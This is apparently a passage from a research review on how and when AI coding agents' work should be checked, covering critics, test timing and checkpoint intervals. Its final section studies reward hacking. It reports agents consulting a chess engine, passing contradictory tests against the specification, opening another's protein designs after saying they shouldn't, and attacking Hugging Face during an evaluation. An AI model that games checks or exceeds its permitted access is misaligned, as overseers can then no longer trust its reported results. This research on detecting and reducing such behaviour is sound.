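None of the 17 designs has a separate critic that reports while the agent is still working. Such systems exist for coding agents. *SWE-VERIFIER*, for example, checks a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Without a direct comparison between an early critic and a late one, we can't tell whether the critic's advantage would shrink or grow if it reported earlier, or by how much.

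The closest evidence comes from other kinds of task. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict at each step whether an agent's run would fail. When the predicted risk was high, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run.

The critic predicted failure very well, rating a failing example as riskier than a successful one about 94 percent of the time, but its interventions mostly lowered success rates. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64 percent to at most 38.5 percent. On GAIA, a set of research and tool-use tasks, it fell from 46.7 percent to at most 16.7 percent. GLM-4.7 lost between zero and about 4 points on HotPotQA. The only statistically significant gain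 was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, a household robot simulation in which the model almost always failed without help.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those that the critic rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it derails:

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

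In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, *p* was about 89 percent, *r* about 12 percent and *d* about 56 percent. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The critic derailed more than half of the runs that would have succeeded, but only about 11 percent of runs were in that group. With the same *r* and *d*, interrupting would lower the success rate if the agent failed less than about 82 percent of the time.

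Agents failed about 45 percent of the Terminal-Bench runs, and the best design for a critic that reviewed finished code raised the success rate by 9.5 points. That critic must have turned at least 21 percent of the failures into successes, and more if it also caused some runs to fail that would have succeeded.

This doesn't show that mid-task critics are a bad idea for coding, because the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* didn't explain to the agent what was wrong. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), by contrast, generates a checklist specific to the action. A warning that a run will probably fail is much less useful than a failing test, and it may push an agent off a correct path. But Vasudev and colleagues showed that a verifier can be accurate and still lower the success rate, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to let it interrupt the agent.

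### Why tests pass more often near the end

Lin and colleagues first studied how agents test when nobody restricts them. They collected 7,745 public trajectories from attempts at SWE-bench tasks by twelve models in four harnesses. Agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average, ranging from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one harness to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another. Most of the newer models tested mainly in the middle and last thirds of the run, while GPT-4 did over 40 percent of its testing in the first third.

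On average, 57.9 percent of the test runs passed, and later runs passed more often than earlier ones in every combination of harness and model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness, the pass rate rose from 42 percent in the first third to 72 percent in the last. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents come to understand the problem better and write more targeted tests.

Even if that's true, it doesn't follow that agents should test late. An early test is often meant to reproduce the bug, so it should fail. In the shop example, an agent that suspected the date function could run it on 03/04/2026, see the wrong month and repair the code. The same test would then pass. The early run would count as a failure in these statistics, although it was more informative than the later one. Agents also tend to stop once their tests pass, so passing tests tend to come last whether or not testing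 late helps. To compare the timings, researchers would have to assign agents to test early or late and compare their final grades.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite correlation in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Agents ran their own new tests an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed to solve and 4.82 times on tasks they solved. Hard tasks lead to both more testing and more failures, so this correlation doesn't show that testing causes failure.

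Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The models started or stopped writing them as requested on 37 to 93 percent of tasks, but the number of tasks they solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the result applies only to tests they write themselves.

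### What happened without test runs

Lin and colleagues gave three coding agents 200 SWE-bench tasks under several rules, ranging from unlimited testing to a ban on testing. Under the ban, the prompt told agents not to run tests, and the software the projects needed was missing.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Solved without test runs | Solved with unlimited test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Lite | 63% | 64% |
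| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 13% | 14% |

For the two commercial agents, the average difference between working with and without test runs was 1.25 points. Without test runs, Claude Code used 56 to 62 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and finished in about half the time, while Codex saved much less. Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite the ban, so the researchers blocked test commands and repeated its SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 63 percent of them.

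Testing before the first edit did little to help agents find the fault. On tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without test runs, it edited at least one correct file 97 percent of the time with them and 98 percent without. Testing after an edit often gave false reassurance. Among tasks that an agent failed both with and without test runs, and on which it had tested its repair, its own tests had passed at least once in 81 percent of cases for Claude Code and in all cases for Codex. As in the shop example, an agent's tests can rest on the same misunderstanding as its code. This may be why a critic with its own tests helped on SWE-bench, while reminders to self-check did little.

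The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from test runs. Each result comes from 100 tasks with one attempt each, and the researchers could show statistically that the difference was smaller than five points in only one of the six comparisons. The models may also have seen some of the repairs in training. Lin and colleagues respond that Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This is only partly convincing, because the benchmark is a selection from an older set of GitHub issues that developers had already resolved. Because the ban on test runs covered the whole task, the experiment also can't show whether early or late runs are more useful.

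OpenCode did best under one of the intermediate rules, a prompt that allowed a budget of one test run. It solved 14 percent of the Lite tasks and 17 percent of the Verified tasks. The researchers suggest that the cap stopped long test output from filling the model's limited context, but their counts show that OpenCode largely ignored the limit. It attempted 12.9 test runs per task on Lite and 11.0 on Verified, about as many as with no limit, so the result doesn't show that a single test works best.

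## How often should checks run, and at which steps?

An agent that gets 99 out of 100 steps right will complete a 100-step task without an error only 37 percent of the time. Later steps also build on earlier ones. In long tasks with many connected parts, "one unchecked intermediate result contaminates everything downstream", according to *VReAct* (2026), a proposal to make verification a standard layer of agent software.

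In a simple model, the best schedule falls between checking every step and checking only at the end, with longer intervals for better agents and for checks that use more resources. But the model treats all steps alike, and experiments with coding agents suggest that checking a few well-chosen steps works better than checking every fifth one.

### The cost of checking every k steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. After every *k* steps, the harness runs a check that uses as many resources as *v* steps. If the work passes, the harness saves it. If it fails, the harness restores the last state that passed, and the agent redoes the *k* steps.

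A stretch of *k* steps is free of errors with probability *p*ᵏ, so the agent needs 1/*p*ᵏ attempts on average to get through it. Each attempt costs *k* + *v*, and the task has *n*/*k* stretches. Measured in steps, this gives

expected cost = (*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *v*) / *p*ᵏ

The table uses *n* = 100, *p* = 0.99 and *v* = 5.

| Steps between checks | Stretches | Chance that a stretch has no error | Expected cost in steps |
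|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99% | 606 |
| 5 | 20 | 95% | 210 |
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 166 |
| 20 | 5 | 82% | 153 |
| 25 | 4 | 78% | 154 |
| 50 | 2 | 61% | 182 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 287 |

Checking every step takes the most total work, because the checks add the equivalent of 500 steps and save very little rework. With a single check at the end, the agent has to do the whole task 2.7 times on average. The total hardly changes when the interval between checks is anywhere from 10 to 25 steps, so a developer needs only a rough idea of the best interval.

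Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives *k*(*k* + *v*) = *v*/(−ln *p*). When *v* is small compared with *k*, the best interval is close to √(*v*/(−ln *p*)). For small error rates, −ln *p* is almost equal to the error rate. In this example, the approximation gives 22 and the exact answer is 20. If *v* is four times as large, checks should run about half as often. An agent that makes one error in 1,000 steps could go about 70 steps between checks, and on a 100-step task, one check or two would work equally well.

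The best interval between checks is the same for short and long tasks, but checking only at the end wastes far more steps on long ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, counts plans of 5 to 30 actions as short and plans of 50 to more than 500 as long. With the same *p* and *v*, a 30-step task takes about 47 steps whether the harness checks once or twice. A 500-step task takes about 760 steps with a check every 20 steps, and about 77,000 with a single check at the end. Nobody would run that many attempts, so in practice the agent would fail.

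The model rests on assumptions that real agents break:

- **Errors are independent.** An agent that misreads a date format will probably misread it again on the next attempt, so a retry achieves less than the formula implies unless the check also explains what was wrong.
- **Rollback is clean and free.** Restoring files doesn't recall an email.
- **The agent never repairs its own mistakes.** Agents often do, and they can also fix a fault that a late check finds without redoing everything. Both make long intervals cheaper than in the table.
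- **Checks are never wrong.** This assumption matters most, and a later part of this section drops it.

Some checks take almost no computation. *VReAct* (2026), a proposal to make verification a standard layer of agent software, recommends testing an agent's work against fixed rules with a few hundred lines of ordinary code that don't call an AI model. If *v* is close to zero and the check is reliable, the model supports running it after every step.

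### Saved states on supercomputers

Engineers who run long calculations on supercomputers face the same choice. They save the state of the calculation at intervals so that a fault does not force them to start again. Young's 1974 formula puts the best interval at about √(2*Cμ*), where *C* is the time needed to save the state and *μ* is the average time between faults. The formula assumes that the system detects each fault immediately, as it would a crash. On average, a crash destroys half an interval's work.

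*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies errors that corrupt data without stopping the program, so that only a verification reveals them. If the program verifies once per interval, a silent error wastes the work of the whole interval instead of half, and the 2 drops out of the formula. The result has the same form as √(*v*/(−ln *p*)), since 1/(−ln *p*) is the average number of steps between errors. With the figures in the table, an agent could go about 32 steps between saves if its errors were obvious at once, compared with 22 if they were silent.

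The supercomputer model also counts the time for saving and the time for verifying separately. When saving is slow, the program can verify several times for each save, which stops it sooner after an error. When verifying is slow, it can save several times between verifications and, after a failure, test the saved states until it finds a good one. The second case usually applies to coding agents, because copying a few changed files takes much less time than running a full test suite or a critic.

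Extra saves are less useful than they look, because the program has to run more verifications as it goes back through them. In one of the paper's examples, a verification took 100 seconds and a save took 6, and the best pattern verified at every third save. Aupy and colleagues mention binary search as a quicker way back, which tests the middle state, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. For a stretch of 20 steps, this takes four or five checks. If each check takes as much work as five steps, the search takes as much work as 20 to 25 steps, so the agent might as well redo the stretch.

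Frequent saves can be dangerous if the system keeps only the latest few. In another example, a machine with 100,000 components kept its last three saves. With saves about 100 minutes apart, the risk of finding an error only after all the clean saves had been replaced was about 1 in 2,600. Faster storage made it efficient to save less than 35 minutes apart, so the three saves covered a much shorter period and the risk rose to 1 in 2. A harness that keeps only its last few snapshots has the same weakness, unless it verifies the work just before each save.

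Stopping for each check adds waiting time to a task. *interwhen* (2026) avoids this by running verifiers alongside a model's reasoning. The model may then build on an error for a little longer before a verifier reports it. In one of their models, Aupy and colleagues prove that such a delay increases the time lost to each error but does not change the best interval between saves. By analogy, the designer of a harness with background checks could mostly ignore the delay when choosing its interval, as long as the delay is short compared with the time between errors.

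### Where factories put their inspectors

Researchers have studied where to place checks on production lines since the 1960s. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) continues a survey that Raz published in 1986 and describes a familiar trade-off. A factory that inspects only finished goods spends little on inspection but has to scrap expensive products. Inspecting unfinished goods costs more, but scrapping them is cheap and the cause of a defect is easier to find.

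Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) lets both the location and the amount of inspection vary. It shows that the cheapest plan is always one of a limited set at the edge of what is possible (an extreme point), so the factory can ignore the mixtures in between. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* gives conditions under which the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it. *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* reaches a similar all-or-nothing result for more complicated production networks.

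A harness could check each step with some probability, even though it has no batch of identical products. The factory results on minimising cost suggest that it should instead always check certain steps and never check the rest, but this doesn't hold universally. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* finds that, when inspection is imperfect, the best policy is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another, but that there are exceptions.

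*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* assumes, like the model above, that defects arise independently at each stage with a known probability. If some steps are riskier than others, evenly spaced checks waste work. Suppose the agent has a 99.5 percent chance of getting each of its 100 steps right, except step 30, where the chance is 50 percent. With five evenly spaced checks, the expected work is about 166 steps. If the harness instead checks just before and just after step 30 and spreads the other three checks over the remaining steps, the expected work falls to about 147 steps, because a failure at step 30 means redoing one step instead of 20.

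### When the checks make mistakes

More than half of the models that Mandroli and colleagues classify assume perfect inspection. Suppose instead that each check rejects 5 percent of correct work (false alarms), passes 10 percent of faulty work (misses), and examines only the stretch of work just before it.

With a check every 20 steps, 82 percent of attempts at a stretch are correct, and 95 percent of those pass. The other 18 percent are faulty, and 10 percent of those pass. About 97.7 percent of accepted stretches are therefore correct, and all five stretches are correct 89 percent of the time (0.977⁵). With one final check, 63 percent of attempts contain an error, so more faulty work passes, and accepted work is correct only 85 percent of the time.

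This small advantage disappears if partial work, such as half-finished code, is harder to judge. If the five checks miss half of the faulty stretches, only 57 percent of accepted work is correct. The poor checks would also seem more efficient, because the harness sends less work back.

A harness can also check both during the task and at the end. The last two rows of the table assume that the final check has a 5 percent false alarm rate and a 10 percent miss rate, and that the agent starts over if its work fails that check.

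| Checks | Accepted work that is correct | Expected cost in steps |
|---|---|---|
| One final check | 85% | 255 |
| Five checks, 10% misses | 89% | 157 |
| Five checks, 50% misses | 57% | 144 |
| Five checks, 10% misses, then a final check | 99% | 189 |
| Five checks, 50% misses, then a final check | 93% | 253 |

Even poor checks during the task are useful when a better one follows at the end. Using both leaves half as many errors as the final check alone, for about the same cost. But this calculation assumes that the final check is independent of the earlier ones, which isn't true if the agent wrote all the tests itself.

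*Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) analyses a Hewlett-Packard plant where later tests were better at detecting faults but repairs became harder. The first test measured each component on a circuit board. It was not very accurate, but it made faults easy to locate. Later tests ran the board under simulated working conditions and then tried the assembled product. They could find subtler faults, but the source of those faults was harder to identify.

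Chevalier and Wein worked out that the plant should reject a board when the probability of a defect exceeds the cost of diagnosing and repairing it now, divided by the expected cost of letting it through. Suppose investigating a possible fault takes an agent two steps. If missing a fault would lead to 20 extra steps later, the harness should send the work back as soon as the chance of a fault passes 10 percent. If a reliable later test would limit that to four extra steps, the early check can be more lenient, and the harness should send the work back only when the chance passes 50 percent.

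The plant's managers vaguely sensed that they were testing too much. Even with large amounts of data, Chevalier and Wein could not estimate everything the model needed, and they applied it only in part. Their policy still did much better than the plant's old one. Developers of agents rarely know *p*, *v* and the miss rate either, so these formulas are more useful for showing which way to adjust the interval than for setting it exactly.

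### Variable Granularity Search

Researchers can test the checking interval more directly in mathematical reasoning, because they can change how often a verifier acts while keeping the verifier the same. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm for this called Variable Granularity Search. It develops several candidate solutions side by side and drops the weaker ones, without ever going back to a saved state. The verifier is a process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a solution. A step is a block of text that ends with a blank line.

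The search has three settings: the number of candidates it keeps (*B*₁), the number of continuations it tries for each (*B*₂), and the number of steps between checks (*g*). It works as follows:

1. The generator, the model that solves the problem, writes *B*₁ × *B*₂ first steps.
2. The verifier scores all the candidates, and the search keeps the best *B*₁.
3. The generator extends each of these by *g* − 1 steps, without checks or alternatives.
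4. It then writes *B*₂ alternative next steps for each.
5. The search returns to the scoring in stage 2 and repeats until the solutions are complete.

When *g* = 1, there is no stage 3 and the verifier scores every step, a method known as beam search. When *g* equals the length of a whole solution, the verifier scores only complete answers and picks the best, which is Best-of-N sampling. Between these two settings, the verifier checks less often as *g* increases.

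If *L* is the length of a solution in steps, *F*g the cost of writing a step and *F*v the cost of scoring one, the total cost is roughly

(*L*/*g*) × *B*₁ × [(*g* − 1 + *B*₂) × *F*g + *B*₂ × *F*v]

For example, suppose the search keeps two candidates and tries two continuations of each. To advance three steps with *g* = 1, the generator writes 12 steps and the verifier scores 12. With *g* = 3, the generator writes eight and the verifier scores four. A larger *g* therefore means fewer alternatives as well as fewer checks, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of checking. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the savings to the steps that the generator no longer has to write.

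The strongest generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best with sparse checks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its peak accuracy was about 4 points higher with *g* = 3 than with *g* = 1. With *g* = 3, the model reached about 88 percent using a quarter of the computing that *g* = 1 needed to reach 87.5 percent. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B peaked at *g* = 2 and did worse at *g* = 4. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step.

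The simple model predicts the same pattern, since a higher *p* makes the best interval longer. Chen and colleagues explain that a strong generator can write longer correct passages, so the search can use its computing on more candidates rather than on frequent checks. They also found that the verifier's scores often barely change from one step to the next, and they suggest that scoring an unfinished thought may add noise. The comparison between generators is confounded, however, because the 1.5B model worked with a much larger verifier than the other two.

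Harder problems within the MATH collection needed more frequent checks, especially when the search could try only a few candidates. But on AIME, a set of more advanced problems, all three pairs tended to do better with less frequent checks once they had a medium or large budget. A broader search may help more on these problems, or the verifier's scores for individual steps may be less reliable. The second explanation would fit the calculation above, in which frequent checks that missed many errors did worse than one good check at the end.

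Chen and colleagues also chose *g* separately for each level of difficulty, using 250 practice problems. With 64 candidates per problem, accuracy rose to 90.1 percent, compared with 87.0 for beam search and 87.6 for Best-of-N, with about half the compute. A variant of beam search that explores more diverse solutions was the closest alternative, at 89.2 percent. The largest gain the paper reports, 3.6 points over Best-of-N, comes from a version that chose *g* on the test problems. All versions also relied on difficulty labels supplied with the problems, which a working agent would not have.

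When compute was plentiful, a large verifier that scored every second step beat a small one that scored every step. The independent critics described earlier are a more extreme example of using fewer but stronger checks, because they gave coding agents a single thorough review at completion.

### What GRACE adds

*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi, 2026) tries to calculate the best checking frequency from the difficulty of the problem, the accuracy of the verifier and the computing budget. Its framework, GRACE, assumes that finer checking makes the verifier more accurate but leaves less of the budget for generating candidates. The paper claims to prove that scoring only finished answers is better below a critical budget and scoring steps is better above it.

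The algorithm first has a small model estimate how difficult a problem is. It then calculates the best checking frequency and how many candidates the budget allows, generates and scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. On MATH-500, it solved 78.5 percent of the problems, compared with 76.1 for beam search and 73.8 for Best-of-N. On AIME, it scored 36.7 percent against 33.3, but that is a difference of only one problem in a set of 30.

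The theory has serious faults. Krasniqi and colleagues define "difficulty" as the probability that a random attempt is correct, so a high value means an easy problem, but they interpret their theorem as if it meant a hard one. Their formula for success also never falls below the probability that at least one candidate is correct. A poor verifier can pick a wrong candidate even when a correct one is available, so the formula makes choosing a correct candidate look easier than it is.

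Their own results do not show the claimed switch either. On easy problems, scoring finished answers did better with both four candidates (88.3 against 85.7 percent) and 32 (89.7 against 87.4). On hard problems, scoring steps led by 2.6 points with four candidates and by 7.7 with 32. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite effect, as sparser checks became more competitive when the computing budget grew. The two studies agree more on difficulty. Apart from the AIME results, harder problems needed more frequent checks.

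### Checking selected steps

*SWE-VERIFIER* applies selective checking to coding agents. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scores each action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores all of them, and the harness carries out the highest-scoring one. Since the harness acts only after this comparison, it doesn't have to roll back rejected actions.

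To train the small model, the researchers collected contrasting actions from stronger and weaker models at the same points in successful coding runs. They ran each action to see its result, and GPT-5.6 then scored the actions. The table shows results on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with the spread between runs after the ± sign. Costs are multiples of the cost without checks.

| What the verifier checks | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
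|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Three finished runs, to choose one | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Every step, using the agent's own model | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
| Every step, using the untrained small model | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, using the untrained small model | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
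| Selected steps, using the trained small model | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |

With the trained model, the harness compared alternatives at fewer than 4 percent of steps, or about one and a half times per task. This matched or beat the other methods with MiniMax-M2.7. With DeepSeek, it performed as well as choosing among finished runs, at about a quarter of the cost.

Choosing among finished runs worked badly with MiniMax, even though at least one of the three runs had succeeded on 82.2 percent of the tasks. MiniMax, which was also the judge, often chose a failed run instead. The GRACE formula leaves out this kind of judging error.

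The gains from selective checking are small compared with the spread. An improvement of 1.73 points is about nine tasks out of 500. If the spreads are standard deviations over three runs, as they appear to be, the gain is a little under two standard errors for MiniMax and about two and a half for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek result is the better test because the researchers used one threshold for all the DeepSeek experiments without separate tuning, whereas they tuned the MiniMax threshold on 202 tasks from the same benchmark. There is much weaker evidence that training the small model improved accuracy, since with MiniMax the trained version solved only one or two more tasks per 500 than the untrained one. Training mainly reduced how often the harness compared alternatives.

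A further experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of frequency because it kept the agent, verifier and tasks the same. On the 202 tuning tasks, MiniMax solved 68.5 percent without checks. With a trained verifier that gave only a score, it solved 72.3 percent when the harness compared alternatives at about one step in 200, and 67.2 percent when the harness compared them at every step. The researchers suggest that their training examples differed more from one another than the alternatives an agent proposes. The verifier may therefore be good at recognising a bad action but poor at ranking several similar ones, so frequent use may add more mistakes than it prevents. The spread on these tasks was about 3.5 points without checks, so even this result is uncertain.

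### Closing steps

Before training the small model, the researchers ran a pilot to test which steps were worth checking. MiniMax-M2.7 compared five of its own proposals at the chosen steps, and another model labelled each step by phase.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
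| Fixing the fault | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Validating the repair | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| All steps | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

In the pilot, checks at fixed intervals did not help, while checks at the closing steps produced the largest gain with the fewest comparisons. But each row except the first comes from a single run, and a gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the spread of the runs without checks. Comparing three proposals at every step solved 76.2 percent of the tasks at 2.16 times the cost in the pilot, but 75.27 percent at 3.35 times the cost in the main experiment. The pilot is a good reason to study closing steps, but it doesn't reliably rank the phases.

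An agent can break a working fix after its last test. In four runs on a task called astropy-14369, MiniMax-M2.7 had to correct how a program reads units of measurement. Each time, it found the fault, repaired it, regenerated a file that the repair depended on and passed its local tests. In two of the runs, it then removed the regenerated file from its changes while tidying up, submitted the rest without testing again, and failed. A check after the repair would have passed in all four runs, but comparing the submission with the tested version would have revealed the missing file.

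Whether the agent knows about the check also matters. In another part of the pilot, the researchers told MiniMax-M2.7 that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. The share of solved tasks fell to about 70 percent. The way the agent moved from exploring the code to fixing it also changed, and the researchers suspect that having to produce alternatives disrupted its work.

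*Sage-A1.5* (2026) lets the agent decide when to check. It trains a model for long research tasks on trajectories that include pauses for reflection and the actions that followed, so that the model learns when to verify, what to examine and how to continue. This could adapt to a task better than a fixed rule. But it relies on the model to decide when to look for its own errors, and the model may not check a wrong assumption if it is confident in it.

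### When a check pays for itself

A good check can save money if it keeps the agent from taking a long detour. *SWE-VERIFIER* estimates the total cost as

(1 − *z*) × {*x*[1 + *αc*(*m* − 1)] + *y*[1 + *c*(*m* − 1)] + *c*(*x* + *βy*)} + *G*

Here *x* and *y* are the costs of the agent's reading and writing in a run without checks. The harness checks a fraction *c* of the steps and compares *m* proposals at each, which shortens the run by a fraction *z*. Rereading the history costs a fraction *α* of the normal price because the provider has stored it. *β* is the cost of the verifier's writing relative to the agent's, and *G* is the cost of deciding which steps to check.

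In the paper's example, reading costs four times as much as writing, *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 2. With three proposals at every step, the total cost is 2.92 times the original, made up of 1.12 for reading, 0.60 for writing and 1.20 for the verifier. To break even, the run would have to become 66 percent shorter, or 42 percent shorter if the verifier were free. With checks at 15 percent of the steps, it would have to become 22 percent shorter, or 10 percent with a free verifier. With checks at 5 percent of the steps, those figures fall to 9 and 3 percent.

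Checking every step produced the largest reductions in run length in the main experiment, 17 percent for MiniMax and 19 percent for DeepSeek. With the trained verifier and selective checks, the average MiniMax run stayed almost exactly the same length. Selective checking therefore added little overhead because it was rare, but it did not offset that overhead by shortening runs.

The reported costs also leave out the small verifier, which the researchers ran on their own hardware and counted as free. The verifier has to score every proposed action, even when the harness compares alternatives for only a few of them. If reading the history cost the verifier a tenth of what it costs the agent, running the verifier would add about 8 percent to the total at the example prices, nearly doubling the 9 percent overhead for MiniMax.

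## Do checks during the task reduce cheating on the final evaluation?

Checks during the task reduce cheating in some designs and increase it in others, because an agent that learns the result of a check can use it to repair its work or to find out what the verifier accepts. In one set of experiments with coding agents, cheating fell sharply when researchers hid the tests. It also fell sharply for some models when they could stop and report a problem. Extra rounds of feedback from tests the agents could already see made them cheat slightly more.

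Cheating here means reward hacking by agents that are already trained. It need not be deliberate. An agent that keeps adjusting a program until the visible tests pass can end up with one that does little besides pass those tests.

### When a shortcut is worth taking

Suppose the shop's owner accepts the sales table only if the April total matches a known figure, and the agent can read that figure. If the agent can't work out why its own total is wrong, it could admit failure or type the known figure into the table. Cheating is tempting because the score depends on one result, the agent can see what the grader uses, and finding the error is hard.

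Agents often have more access to their grader than a student has in an exam. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warn that the tools that let an agent solve complex problems also let it cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation organisation METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

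*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which agents played chess with a chess engine within reach. One version of the prompt asked the agents to show that they could beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent can do on its own. GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90 percent of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30 percent. When the prompt asked about their ability against other players instead, the rates fell to 15 percent and zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, and the new wording may also have made it clearer that the agents were supposed to play unaided.

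Checks between steps can affect each of these conditions in both directions.

| What makes cheating attractive | How checks between steps can help | How they can make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on one result | Credit for partial progress lowers the stakes | The agent has more scores to game |
| The agent can see or reach the grader | A hook can block access, and frequent checks leave less room for a hidden shortcut | Each result shows the agent more of what the check accepts |
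| The honest route is hard | An early failure arrives while the repair is still small | Repeated failures suggest that honest work will not pass |

### What repeated failure does

Even a perfectly accurate check can make cheating more attractive by showing that honest work has failed. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the agent can do the task at all. If it can, each honest attempt has a 50 percent chance of passing. A shortcut would have a 10 percent chance.

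At the start, an honest attempt has a 25 percent chance of passing, compared with 10 percent for the shortcut. The honest attempt's chance falls to 17 percent after one failure, 10 percent after two, and below 6 percent after three. At that point, an agent that cared only about passing would switch to the shortcut. If it could submit only once, it would never reach that point. Language models may not calculate like this, but an agent trained to pass tests could behave as if it did.

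*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating on tasks that agents could not pass honestly. The researchers altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the altered SWE-bench tasks when a single expected value was wrong and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other.

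The researchers then let agents submit up to ten times instead of once, with feedback on failed tests. The average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33 to 38 percent, and the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent.

This comparison is fairly close to a test of timing, because the models and the tests stayed the same. If all eight models attempted all 349 tasks, the five-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agents that got more feedback also got more attempts, and agents could read the tests in both conditions. The comparison therefore shows the effect of extra rounds when agents can see the tests. It doesn't show whether an early check leads to more cheating than a late one.

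The extra rounds may still be worthwhile, since most real tasks have an honest solution. If 5 percent of a team's tasks had contradictory tests, the extra rounds would, at these rates, lead to about 28 more passes and two or three more cheats per 1,000 tasks. Some of those passes could also be cheats. Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts that an automated monitor had flagged on solvable tasks, and most contained cheating.

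Letting agents report a faulty task had a much larger effect. Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase to submit when they found an error in the task, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a relatively small loss of performance on the solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A harness could offer the same option under end-of-task grading, so the benefit doesn't depend on checking early. The result does show that a verification loop should let the agent report that a task can't be done, instead of accepting only another attempt.

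But difficulty doesn't always increase cheating. Agents cheated more on impossible versions of originally easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because an agent needs time to understand a complicated codebase before it can find a way to cheat.

*CheatBench* contains extreme cases of repeated failure. It gave nine agents tasks in ten categories, each with an opportunity to cheat. Several tasks included a checker that the agent could call while it worked, and some of these rejected all honest work. The checker for protein designs, for example, accepted only sequences that the researchers had planted. After seven rejections, Claude Opus 5 looked for a colleague's submitted designs, wrote that it shouldn't read them, and then opened the file.

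On the protein task, the cheating rate ranged from 10 percent for Muse Spark 1.3 to 100 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Every rejection these agents received was a false alarm, which suggests that rejecting good work can also lead agents to cheat. But Phan and colleagues did not run the task without the checker, so it is unclear how much of the cheating the rejections caused.

### Twenty tries at a faulty check

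Retries make wrong work more likely to pass a check, even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. Suppose a check has a 5 percent chance of passing a wrong attempt. If the agent makes *k* independent wrong attempts, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Wrong attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

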